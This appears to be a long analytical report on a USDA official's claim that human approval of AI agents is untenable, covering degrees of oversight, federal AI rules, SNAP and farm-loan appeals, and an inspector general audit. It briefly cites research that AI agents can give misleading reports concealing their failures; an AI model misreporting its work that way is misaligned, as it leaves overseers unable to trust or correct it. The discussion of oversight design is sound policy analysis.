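# A USDA official's claim that keeping a human in the AI loop is "untenable"

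## What the USDA official said

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that keeping a "human in the loop" is "untenable" because government no longer has the resources for it. The phrase usually means that a person must approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. It is common among people who work on AI in the US government, and one trade reporter calls it a "popular adage". Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to people. The conditions he attached concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps by using software tools. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can change files, accounts or settings.

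USDA's stated mission is to lead on food, agriculture, natural resources and rural life. Its work includes expanding markets for farm products, keeping food safe and caring for public lands. USDA's *Office of the Chief Information Officer* says the IT office's main job is to supervise and coordinate how the department's agencies design, buy, maintain, use and dispose of information technology. The office has a cybersecurity center that monitors the department's systems and a support center that relies on both federal employees and contractors, according to USDA's *OCIO Centers and Sub-Centers*.

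Rojas does not run the IT office. USDA's *OCIO Leadership* names Samuel Berry as chief information officer and Kimberly Jackson as his deputy. No known USDA document adopts Rojas's statement as policy.

He was speaking at the Innovation Summit of FedInsider, a publisher that holds events for federal officials and their suppliers. GovEvents' *Innovation Summit 2026* (2026) lists the subtitle as "AI Dominates the Landscape" and places the event at the Ritz-Carlton on a Wednesday afternoon. The program included officials and people from OpenAI, Dell, Fortinet, Intel and other companies that sell to government. One of the summit's stated aims was to move AI from pilot programs to agency-wide use, so the audience had largely decided to use AI already.

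### Whose words are whose

FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, published the remark the next day. K. Sophie Will's article, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026), mixes direct quotation with paraphrase, which affects what Rojas can fairly be held to.

Of keeping a human in the AI loop, the official said, "I think that's untenable in our industry or in government", because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He concluded that government would have to "get smarter" and use the tools "so we can have them do the work, and then report back to us".

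The quoted words do not include the phrase "human in the loop". Will supplies the meaning of "that" in the sentence just before the quotation, where she writes that cutbacks have left the agency without the resources and contract support for a human in the loop. Her paraphrase is probably right, since Rojas's proposal makes little sense except as a reply to people who want human approval. But "contract support" (help from outside contractors) and "cutbacks" are her words, as are the "staffing" cuts in her opening sentence. Rojas himself is quoted blaming a lack of "resources", which could mean people, contracts, money or time. Checking his claim against USDA's headcount therefore tests Will's paraphrase at least as much as what Rojas said.

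The paraphrase and the quotation also differ in scope. Will places the shortage at "the agency", meaning USDA. Rojas spoke of "our industry" and of "government", and did not name his department in that sentence. Given his job, he presumably meant the IT or IT security industry. Taken literally, his claim is much broader than the paraphrase, and slightly odd, because cuts at a federal department cannot explain a shortage in a whole industry. The shortage would need another cause, such as AI systems producing work faster than any employer can find people to check it, but Rojas does not make that argument in the words Will quotes.

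FedScoop's headline ties the one quoted word, "untenable", to a cause, "due to cuts", in its own phrasing. It also leaves out the word "always". Will writes in her first sentence that Rojas pushed back on the idea of "always" keeping a human in the loop. Rejecting "always" means accepting that some tasks can run without prior approval, as many people who favor human review would. The headline reads as a rejection of the practice altogether. "Always" is also Will's word, so it cannot settle what Rojas meant, but the conditions he went on to list fit the milder reading better.

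### His conditions

Rojas wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", meaning a narrow task and access only to what that task needs. According to Will, Rojas would let agents run without a human in the loop only where an agency also meets three requirements. It must have "a really good risk management framework", an organized way of finding an IT system's risks and deciding which to accept. It must have analyzed its networks. And it must have a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the outside. Rojas said USDA has a great one.

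He also included zero trust, a security design that checks every access request, wherever in the network it comes from. He said that with it, "We can do continuous monitoring of those networks and the tools." He said the arrangement as a whole "strikes a balance".

All of these measures limit what an agent can reach, or record what it does. None of them has a person check whether a particular decision is correct. An agent with minimal privileges inside a well-guarded network can still misread a form. Rojas is a security lead, and he spoke mostly about intruders and access. In the published remarks, at least, his only provision for ordinary mistakes is the report the tool sends when it finishes.

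He spoke of the arrangement as still to come. He said it will take unconventional thinking "that we're still trying to develop today", and he described what government is "going to have to" do. Will's article gives no example of an agent that already works this way at USDA.

### Vendors and regulation

Much of the AI that an agency uses comes inside products it buys, and Rojas said that vendors, several of whom were on the day's program, would have to "really up their game" in how they build AI into those products. If the tools need to improve before agencies can rely on them, some of the safety his proposal depends on does not exist yet, although he says the shortage of resources already does. An agency that drops human approval now would be doing without it while the tools still fall short.

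The official said the country needs to start "coalescing around development of some rules and regulations". He "kind of" disagrees with the Trump administration's position, which he described as giving AI companies "free rein" to develop. He cited railroads and nuclear energy as past examples of good regulation. The aim, in his view, is to use AI tools safely and to protect against "bad actors", among whom he counted China and Russia.

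Wanting stricter rules for AI companies is consistent with wanting fewer approvals inside an agency. A factory can drop its final inspection if it trusts its suppliers, and rules on suppliers are one way to build that trust. In October 2026, though, the official was still only hoping for both the rules and the better products.

### What he had said before

Rojas had spoken about AI at USDA at least twice earlier in the year. In April, at a federal cybersecurity summit in Arlington, Virginia, he described how the department used AI against the previous year's avian flu outbreak. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Agencies Navigate Tradeoffs Between AI Speed, Security* (2026), USDA ran convolutional neural networks, which suit images, on geographic data to map poultry farms and predict where outbreaks were most likely. Inspectors then went to the farms. Rojas called it a "pretty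 successful operation", but the article includes no supporting figures.

The case shows how software and people can divide work without anyone approving each output. The model picks the places and a person inspects them, so a false entry on the map leads to a wasted trip and the inspector discovers the error on arrival. If the model misses a farm, though, nobody goes there to notice the error.

His other statement is harder to reconcile with what he said in October. At the Carahsoft DevSecOps Conference in Reston, Virginia (DevSecOps means building security into software development from the start), Rojas said that "keeping the human in the loop is going to be key". GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Experts Urge Rigorous Testing Before Deploying AI Tools* reports that he said this on a "Tuesday", but the article is undated. The conference was almost certainly the one on 28 July 2026. GovEvents'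 *DevSecOps Conference 2026* (2026) lists an event of that name on that Tuesday, at Carahsoft's address in Reston, with GovCIO as sponsor. Two people quoted in the article, Anil Chaudhry of the Transportation Department and Nihal Singh of Moody's, are among the listed speakers. Rojas is not, but according to the listing the agenda was still changing.

The "key" and "untenable" statements came twelve weeks apart. Their wording conflicts, but they seem to concern different tasks. In July Rojas was discussing AI cybersecurity tools and the need for guardrails around them. He talked about making sure that USDA had "vetted the proper uses of those tools", that the right people had access, and that software continually scanned applications and platforms. His line about the human came directly after this and began with "So", which suggests that the human's job is to choose the tool, decide what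 it is for and control who may use it. That job does not require a person to approve each thing the tool does, so it would not count as a human in the loop under the strict definition of the term.

In October he was talking about agents that do the work themselves. This is consistent with his July remarks, since a person could vet an agent as he described in July, set it running, and read its report afterwards as he described in October. The technical content also hardly changed between the two events, with zero trust and continuous monitoring appearing in both.

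Their role did change between July, when Rojas offered them together with the human, and October, when he gave them as the reason an agency could manage without one. GovCIO's reporter, without quoting Rojas, also wrote of keeping humans in the "decision loop", which suggests a stronger role than vetting tools. Rojas may have changed his mind over the summer, or used a popular phrase loosely the first time. Most likely he meant different tasks and was careless with the label, but neither article includes an explanation from him.

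USDA appears not to have responded publicly to the October remark, and published reactions are hard to find. The closest thing to a rebuttal came at the summit, where Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of humans in the loop.

### The argument in four premises

Rojas made a few remarks at a conference and did not set out a formal case. There is an argument in them all the same, and it is easier to test once its parts stand separately:

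1. Human approval of what AI systems do needs staff and contractors.
2. Government no longer has enough of them.
3. Agents with narrow access, under constant monitoring, can work first and report afterwards at an acceptable risk.
4. Agencies must use AI for the work anyway.

The conclusion is that agencies should let AI tools act without prior approval and have people read the reports.

Premises 1 and 2 are based on his word "resources" and on Will's paraphrase of the rest. For premise 1, the burden depends on what people have to approve. Signing a finished document takes little time, but signing off on every step an agent takes to produce it may take more time than the agent saves. USDA's records can confirm or refute premise 2 for USDA, but not for "government" or "our industry". Premise 3 matters most to his argument. All his conditions apply to it, and "strikes a balance" is as close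 as he came to saying that the remaining risk is acceptable, though he did not say to whom or for which tasks.

Rojas never stated premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. An agency that no longer has the staff to approve AI's work could give AI fewer tasks, require approval only for tasks where a mistake would hurt someone, or ask for the staff back. The shortage leads to AI agents working without approval only if the agency has already ruled out doing less with AI.

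In 2026 a federal IT official had some grounds for ruling that out. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, 2026), a May report from the department's internal watchdog, the inspector general, states in its background section that agencies must take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" to AI. The report went to Jackson, the deputy chief information officer. USDA's own AI strategy (2025) set "trusted and scalable AI use" as a goal. Across the government, agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, and about half of the 2025 total had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to the summit listing from GovEvents. This is real pressure to adopt AI, but it is not an order to use AI on any particular task, least of all one that nobody has time to check.

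## What "human in the loop" means and what weaker oversight looks like

People use "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* (2026), an article about the Department of Transportation, the phrase means that a team member controls "whether an AI tool starts or stops an action". Those are different kinds of control, because a tool that cannot start without a person does nothing while that person is away, whereas a tool that the person can only stop keeps running.

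*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference. It compares a person in the loop to a gate, because the process produces no result without their contribution. A person "on the loop" is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can halt or change it. An older scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels: at one, the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the person is distracted, the computer does nothing at the first level but goes ahead at the second.

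One machine can work under several kinds of human oversight at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car needs its driver's approval before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the kind of action.

### Six degrees of oversight

The table runs from the most human control to the least.

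| Degree of oversight | Who acts first | Harm possible before a person knows | What staff time depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Person | None, unless the approver misses an error | Number of actions |
| Approval of a plan or batch | Person | Departures from the plan, and errors buried in the batch | Number and length of plans or batches |
| Watching, with power to stop | System | Whatever happens faster than the watcher can react | Hours the system runs |
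| Review of everything afterwards | System | Everything since the last review | Amount of work the system does |
| Review of a sample | System | Errors outside the sample, possibly for good | Size of the sample |
| Review on complaint or appeal | System | Everything until an affected person objects | Number of complaints |

Suppose an agent has to close 400 unused staff accounts. If a person spends half a minute approving each closure, the job takes them three hours and twenty minutes, and the agent has to wait for each approval. Approving the whole list at once is quicker, and the approver may notice that it includes an entire office by mistake. But they are then approving closures nobody has checked individually, and trusting the agent to keep to the list, which it may not do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced software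 developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Approving actions in a batch still keeps a human in the loop, since nothing takes effect until someone agrees. While waiting for approval, a well-built system suspends only the steps that depend on the pending action and continues with the rest, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

When a person is watching the system, the system acts first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the watcher needs some way to tell a bad action from one that is only unusual. Closing accounts at three in the morning, for example, is unusual but may be fine. Speed also matters, because an agent that closes all 400 accounts in ten seconds will finish before the watcher can stop it.

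Reviewing an AI system's actions afterwards can repair some damage, but it cannot prevent the act. Baum and Laux describe such review as correcting the system's future behavior. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Such feedback can improve later answers, but students have already received the earlier ones.

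Sampling usually catches recurring faults but often misses rare ones. If 20 of the 400 closures were wrong, a reviewer checking a random sample of 60 would have a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one was wrong, the chance of finding it would be 15 percent. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample.

Waiting for complaints takes the least effort from an agency, because the people affected find the errors. But it depends on those people knowing that something happened. An employee whose account has been closed will call the help desk within the hour, but someone a system has passed over may never find out. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for AI in federal agencies, counts among the risks of AI cases where a system "silently declines to take an action".

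### Where "report back" falls

"Do the work, and then report back to us" describes after-the-fact review, because people learn what the agent did only after it has acted. It is unclear from the remarks Will quotes whether someone would read every report, a sample, or only those that set off an alarm.

Rojas's argument depends on the answer. Reviewing actions after they happen instead of before doesn't save much staff time by itself, because reading 400 reports of closed accounts takes about as long as approving 400 closures. The agent no longer has to wait for approval, and the reviewer can read the reports at a convenient time, but the large savings come from reading less. An agency without the staff to approve the work probably doesn't have the staff to read all the reports either, so "report back" is likely to move toward checking a sample or waiting for complaints.

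A short summary written by the agent would save reading time, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures. A reviewer therefore needs records that the agent did not write. The continuous monitoring Rojas mentioned could supply some of these records. It would also count as having a human on the loop, as long as a person sees the alarms in time and can stop the agent.

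His "minimal privileges, minimal role" is a limit that people set in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the best scholarly case for something like his proposal. The paper describes a hypothetical research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She gains little from the agent if she has to approve every message, but if she looks only at overall patterns she will miss what matters to her in particular messages. The paper proposes that she write down the agent's rules, limits and values beforehand, along with the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she would inspect its logs and stated reasons, and revise the rules.

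Managers delegate to staff in much the same way, but a manager can ask whether an employee sees why something matters, and employees pick up unwritten norms at work. Baum and colleagues argue that for an agent, these reasons and norms have to be explicit. That is more than Rojas asked for. Minimal privileges limit which files an agent can open, but they don't determine which letters it should leave for a person to answer. His published remarks don't mention any point at which an agent must stop and ask.

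*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also accepts that it is "impossible" for people to approve each action in a long chain. That is a little strong, since an agent can be built to ask at every step, though it would lose most of its speed. The paper recommends a mix of approval points, live monitoring and batch review, matched to the risk and reversibility of each action. Approval requirements can loosen as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Rojas instead cited a shortage of reviewers, which explains why an agency would want to stop reviewing but is not evidence that the agent is ready.

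His proposal would also have reduced human oversight further than most systems in one survey did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which Pan and colleagues found that 68 percent of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Who answers for the result

Oversight is the ability to notice and correct what a system does, while accountability means answering for it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, cites a definition that the US and the EU agreed on in 2023, under which an accountable person or organization must account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results openly. The person who is accountable may not be the one overseeing the system. A department head answers for thousands of decisions without seeing them, and a contractor may watch an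 agent all day but answer for very little.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats human review and accountability as separate benefits when it writes that documentation can "improve human review processes, and bolster accountability". Its risk framework, in the copy at myctrl.tools, recommends that organizations define and differentiate people's roles in overseeing AI. OMB requires a named individual to sign for the risk of the AI uses with the most serious effects. The signature establishes who is accountable for the risk, but it is not a check on any particular decision.

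An agency remains responsible for an AI agent's actions even if it stops requiring a human to approve them. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. This is a moral claim and may not match the law. At USDA, it would make the officials who set an agent's limits answerable for its actions.

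Some computer scientists also use "human in the loop" to describe people's role in designing and testing AI, such as labeling the examples from which a system learns. The vetting of tools that Rojas described in July is this kind of work. It matters, but it happens before the system is used on a real case. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, because agents are meant to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions.

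In FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* (2026), Arthur D. Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argues that agencies ask whether a human reviewer exists when they should ask what that reviewer has the power to do. He says a reviewer can satisfy the requirement on paper but lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. He argues that governance starts long before any single decision, with procurement choices, audit trails, procedures for escalating problems, and officials who can suspend a system and take responsibility when it fails. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), he adds that whether an agency gets usable logs and the right to intervene depends on its contracts.

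Sidney offers no cases or figures, but the distinction is sound. It gives Rojas's position some support, because if a human's presence guarantees so little, removing the human may lose little. It also weakens that position, because most of what Sidney wants instead still takes staff to write the procedures, read the audit trail and know enough to shut the system down.

### In the loop only in name

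Philosophers reached a similar conclusion through the debate on autonomous weapons, where the idea of "meaningful human control" began. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes its spread to civilian AI. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough, citing the case of a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. They set two conditions for control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. They think highly autonomous systems can meet both conditions, so in their view control does not require a human to approve every act.

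Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn to the individual reviewer. An effective one has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can direct his or her own actions and attention, and wants to reduce the risk. The account closures show how easily these fail:

- A reviewer with ten minutes for 400 closures has a second and a half for each, which is too short to learn anything about the account.
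- A reviewer who sees the agent's recommendation but not the account's history has nothing to compare it with.
- A reviewer whose refusals a supervisor always reverses has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work.

In all of these cases, the approval step exists but blocks nothing. Frequent requests make this worse by causing what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends letting routine work proceed within set limits and keeping review for cases where human judgment makes a difference, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

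Approval without real review can itself do harm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls it "procedural theater". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. In that position, a clerk who clicks "approve" all day mainly serves to take the blame when something goes wrong.

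Rojas's claim is strongest here. If USDA's reviewers have only seconds per item, approval at every step is untenable, and dropping it would reduce safety only slightly. But the short review time is also a reason to require fewer approvals and give reviewers time to do them properly.

### Five tasks

Which human approvals to keep depends on the task, including whether anyone can undo the action, how quickly an error would show, and who would bear the harm. Undoing an action has to include undoing its consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists "external impact", the effects that remain after someone has restored the system, as a separate problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a human only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

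The tasks below are illustrations. USDA did use AI to choose poultry farms for inspection, but it is not known to handle the other four tasks this way.

**Sorting security alerts.** An agent ranks warnings from the department's networks and closes those it judges harmless. Analysts can quickly reopen a closed alert, but they cannot take back data that an intruder has copied in the meantime. They can recognize a false alarm as soon as they look into it, but a missed attack may go unnoticed for months and can harm employees or farmers whose records were stolen. Letting the agent rank alerts without approval seems reasonable. If it also closes them, somebody should regularly check a sample of the closed ones. There may be no time to ask for approval before blocking an attack in progress, and OMB accepts that human approval is impracticable for some automatic safety mechanisms.

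Rojas's claim is most plausible for installing software patches. Technicians can usually return a machine to its earlier version, and a bad patch is usually noticed quickly because something stops working. The agent can start with a few unimportant machines and continue only if they keep running. An error mostly affects the department's own staff, and waiting for approval is also risky because it leaves the security hole open. A person should still approve a patch if it alters a database irreversibly or if the system serves the public.

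**Choosing poultry farms for bird-flu inspection.** The serious errors here are the farms that the model leaves out, where an infection could spread before an inspector arrives. That spread could not be undone, and it would hurt the farmer and the neighbors first, then perhaps shoppers. According to GovCIO Media & Research, the outbreak killed millions of birds and drove up poultry prices. Approving the list line by line would not help much, since the approver cannot see which farms are missing. Sending inspectors to some farms that the model rated as low risk would be more useful. "Work first, report back" is plausible here, as long as the reports cover those farms too.

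A person should decide when to release a crop forecast that moves markets, because the department can correct a wrong figure but cannot reverse the trades people made on it. People would spot an absurd number within minutes, but a believable error might stand until the harvest, and the losses would fall on farmers and traders who had no part in the mistake. A shortage of staff is a poor excuse for skipping this approval, since forecasts are few and scheduled, and approving one takes little time compared with preparing it. An agent could do much of the preparation.

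In principle, an appeal can reverse the refusal of a farm loan, but the planting season may be over by then. Wrong refusals are also unusually hard to detect. A bad approval eventually shows up as a missed payment, but a farmer who was wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so wrong refusals look the same as right ones in the agency's records. The applicant bears the consequences and may not know enough about the reasons for the refusal to contest it. OMB presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on federal loans, and that label brings extra duties.

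A shortage of reviewers would also hurt most in lending, because each file takes time and there can be many of them. To save time, an agency could let an AI agent collect documents, flag missing ones, and perhaps clear the simplest approvals within a low limit, where a mistake would lose the government money but wouldn't make a farmer miss the season. A loan officer would still need to review refusals, with the whole file, the time to read it and the authority to approve the loan.

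## What federal rules require and where USDA stands

No government-wide AI rule expressly requires a loan officer to approve a refusal before an AI system sends it. The main rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. It covers almost the whole executive branch, except for AI inside national security systems. OMB wanted to speed up adoption and told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". It also set minimum safeguards, but only for high-impact AI. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a farmer who thinks USDA has ignored the safeguards would need some other legal ground to challenge the department in court.

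### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect must be on people's rights or privacy; their access to credit, housing, jobs or critical government services; health or safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets, such as information the government has marked as sensitive.

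OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Some are routine at USDA, including food safety mechanisms, deciding on federal loans, checking whether people still qualify for benefits, and detecting fraud. The list also covers hiring, promoting and dismissing federal employees. An official who believes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary.

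Having a person check the output does not by itself take an AI use out of the high-impact category. OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But human review can still affect the classification, because it depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. A loan officer who reads the whole file and weighs the evidence treats the AI system's score as one input among several. Without the loan officer, the score becomes the only basis for the decision. Dropping human review can therefore make the safeguards apply to an AI use that was previously exempt.

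Agencies have some freedom in how they interpret the definition. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's list includes pre-employment screening and hiring, so the advice seems to depend on the AI only supporting an evaluation. The advice would be much harder to apply to software that rejected applicants by itself.

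### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, OMB requires seven practices. Most of them come with a qualification that leaves the agency some discretion.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the AI against expected real-world outcomes and plan for its risks | An agency that cannot see the code or model may test by querying the service |
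| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, get an independent review, and have an official sign for the risk | The reviewer may work at the agency, if they took no part in development |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test the AI and have people review it periodically for harmful effects | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | The agency sets the schedule |
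| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention and accountability, plus a fail-safe | Oversight must be "suitable"; a fail-safe is due "when practicable" |
| Remedies | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the AI, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The fifth practice comes closest to requiring a human in the loop. Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", though OMB does not define "suitable". They must also provide an "appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

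The better reading of this practice is that agencies may choose a form of oversight other than human approval if they can show that it suits the task. The practice mentions human approval only in a footnote on automatic safety mechanisms, where OMB accepts that it "would not be practicable" but still requires the agency to decide what oversight and accountability to apply. That footnote is attached to the sentence about fail-safes, and OMB's definition of AI expressly includes fully autonomous systems. If OMB had wanted a person to approve every high-impact action, it could easily have written that. A strict reader could still argue that OMB would not have needed the footnote's example unless approval was the normal requirement.

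Someone watching the system can intervene in an action, but reading about it the next morning is not "intervention." After-the-fact review may still be suitable oversight for an action that is easy to undo. It probably isn't for a loan refused in planting season, so Rojas's "report back to us" would be hard to defend there on its own.

The seven practices apply only to high-impact AI. Agencies can set their own approval rules for other AI uses, as the Transportation Department has been considering, but OMB doesn't require them to.

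### Waivers, pilots and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the seven practices in place. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply, unless the use has a waiver or is a pilot.

The chief AI officer must decide whether to grant a waiver and cannot delegate the decision. Each waiver covers one specific AI application or component. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with the reasons for it.

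A staff shortage could in principle meet the second condition. If a backlog of approvals kept loans from reaching farmers before planting, USDA could call the backlog an unacceptable impediment. But USDA would have to make that case for the loan system specifically and explain it publicly. Rojas's remark about resources is too general to support a waiver, and he isn't the official who could grant one.

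A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the seven practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. USDA could therefore lawfully test an agent with less oversight, but it could not run the agent indefinitely under this exemption.

### What has changed since 2025

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), a December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), adds very little on human oversight. It covers the purchase of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It builds on M-25-21 and leaves that memorandum's oversight practices unchanged. OMB adds that by following both memoranda and related policies, agencies will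 ensure that "humans are accountable for agency actions and decisions involving LLMs". This does not create a duty of prior approval, because people can be accountable for a decision without approving it in advance.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with cyber defense and the most capable AI models. It contains nothing about human oversight of agencies' own AI. One part favors the kind of work Rojas does, ordering the government to establish or expand programs that strengthen AI-enabled defensive tools. Rojas was also hoping for regulation of AI companies, but the order's framework for developers is voluntary, and it expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing of new models.

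OMB does not seem to have issued rules specifically for AI agents. The White House list of OMB memoranda had reached M-26-15 by early July 2026, and none of the titles mentioned agents. The closest was a May memorandum on logging and network visibility as a defense against cyber threats.

In August the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explained how agencies should decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. The guidance expressly sets no policy on AI governance, but an agency that relies on after-the-fact review can't simply discard an AI agent's logs, because some may be records that it must manage by law.

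### Food aid

Federal law comes closest to requiring a human decision in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. States run the program under USDA's supervision. According to USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, the Food and Nutrition Act and federal regulations require states to use merit-system employees, who are government employees hired under official personnel standards, for "certification". These employees must conduct the interviews, decide who is eligible and for how much, and make any change to a case that may affect either. The agency confirms in other guidance that they make the "final decision" on eligibility.

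The requirement concerns contractors more than software. The Food and Nutrition Service reports "systemic failures in the program" after states used private contractors and other outside staff for parts of the certification process. But software is not a merit-system employee either, so a state that let an AI agent decide eligibility would break the rule.

Software may do much of the work around the decision. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) gives examples of "bots", programs that follow fixed rules and use no discretion. In Georgia, a bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches with existing records. A state worker then reviews the case and renews the benefits. Illinois and New Mexico let bots process a household's periodic report without human involvement if the household reports no changes. If anything has changed or is missing,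 the bot passes the report to a worker.

Texas goes further. Its bot compares cases with death records and Social Security data, and if it finds a perfect match for a person living alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action, apparently without anyone approving the notice first. Someone wrongly listed as dead would presumably find out when the letter arrived. The decision can be reviewed after the fact only because the notice goes to the person best placed to spot the mistake.

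States that want to use AI face a stricter process. They need prior approval from the Food and Nutrition Service and must explain how the system will affect access to benefits, privacy and the duties of merit-system staff. They must also describe how they will monitor the system's accuracy and audit its individual actions when someone appeals. A state whose plans conflict with the Act itself would need a demonstration project, a formal experiment that includes an evaluation and must not add to costs.

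The rule on who makes certification decisions may loosen soon. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the Food and Nutrition Service told states in May that it was reviewing the requirement after new OPM guidance on staffing. Meanwhile, it invited states to propose demonstration projects that use other personnel for certification.

Congress has been considering a permanent change. The House farm bill, H.R. 7567, would let states outsource certification, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). When the Congressional Research Service published *The 2026 Farm Bill*, the House had passed the bill and a Senate committee had approved its own version. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group that opposes the change, warns that private contractors would take over work now reserved for trained civil servants. Neither version is about AI, and a contractor's employee is still a person. But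 if a state could hire a company to certify households, the next dispute would be over how much of that work the company could give to software.

### Farmers' right to appeal

Farmers can appeal many USDA decisions on loans and farm programs to the National Appeals Division, an independent office inside the department. This safeguard applies after a decision and doesn't require anyone to approve it beforehand.

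Full automation, however, would raise the question of whether a farmer could appeal a refused loan. The U.S. Code defines an "adverse decision" as one made by "an officer, employee, or committee of an agency" that goes against a participant in a program. If an AI agent refused a loan and no employee looked at the application, USDA could argue that there was no adverse decision to appeal. That argument would probably fail, because the agent acts for the officials who deployed it and because accepting the argument would let an agency abolish appeals by automating its decisions. A farmer might instead argue that the refusal was invalid because nobody with the power to refuse the loan had done so. USDA can avoid both disputes by having a named employee make each refusal.

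M-25-21 supports the same conclusion, because OMB lets agencies use an existing appeals process to meet the sixth practice. A fair hearing would require the department to explain why the system refused the loan, which takes staff time. An agency that saves time by skipping human approval may have to spend some of it defending refusals that a loan officer would have caught.

### What the inspector general found

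USDA's regulations require every IT system, including cloud services and systems that contractors provide, to have an authorization to operate (ATO) before it goes into use, whether or not it involves high-impact AI. An ATO is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's risk and let it run. OMB treats the ATO as separate from the signature on an AI impact assessment, so a high-impact system needs both.

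USDA's Office of Inspector General examined the department's AI between July 2025 and March 2026 and reported on 12 May. The inspectors covered all 82 operational AI uses in USDA's 2024 inventory. They used that inventory because the department didn't publish the 2025 one until January 2026. They found that 73 of the 82 had no authorization to operate before they went into operation and were missing from USDA's database of authorization records. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the database, which leaves seven with both an authorization and the documents to support it.

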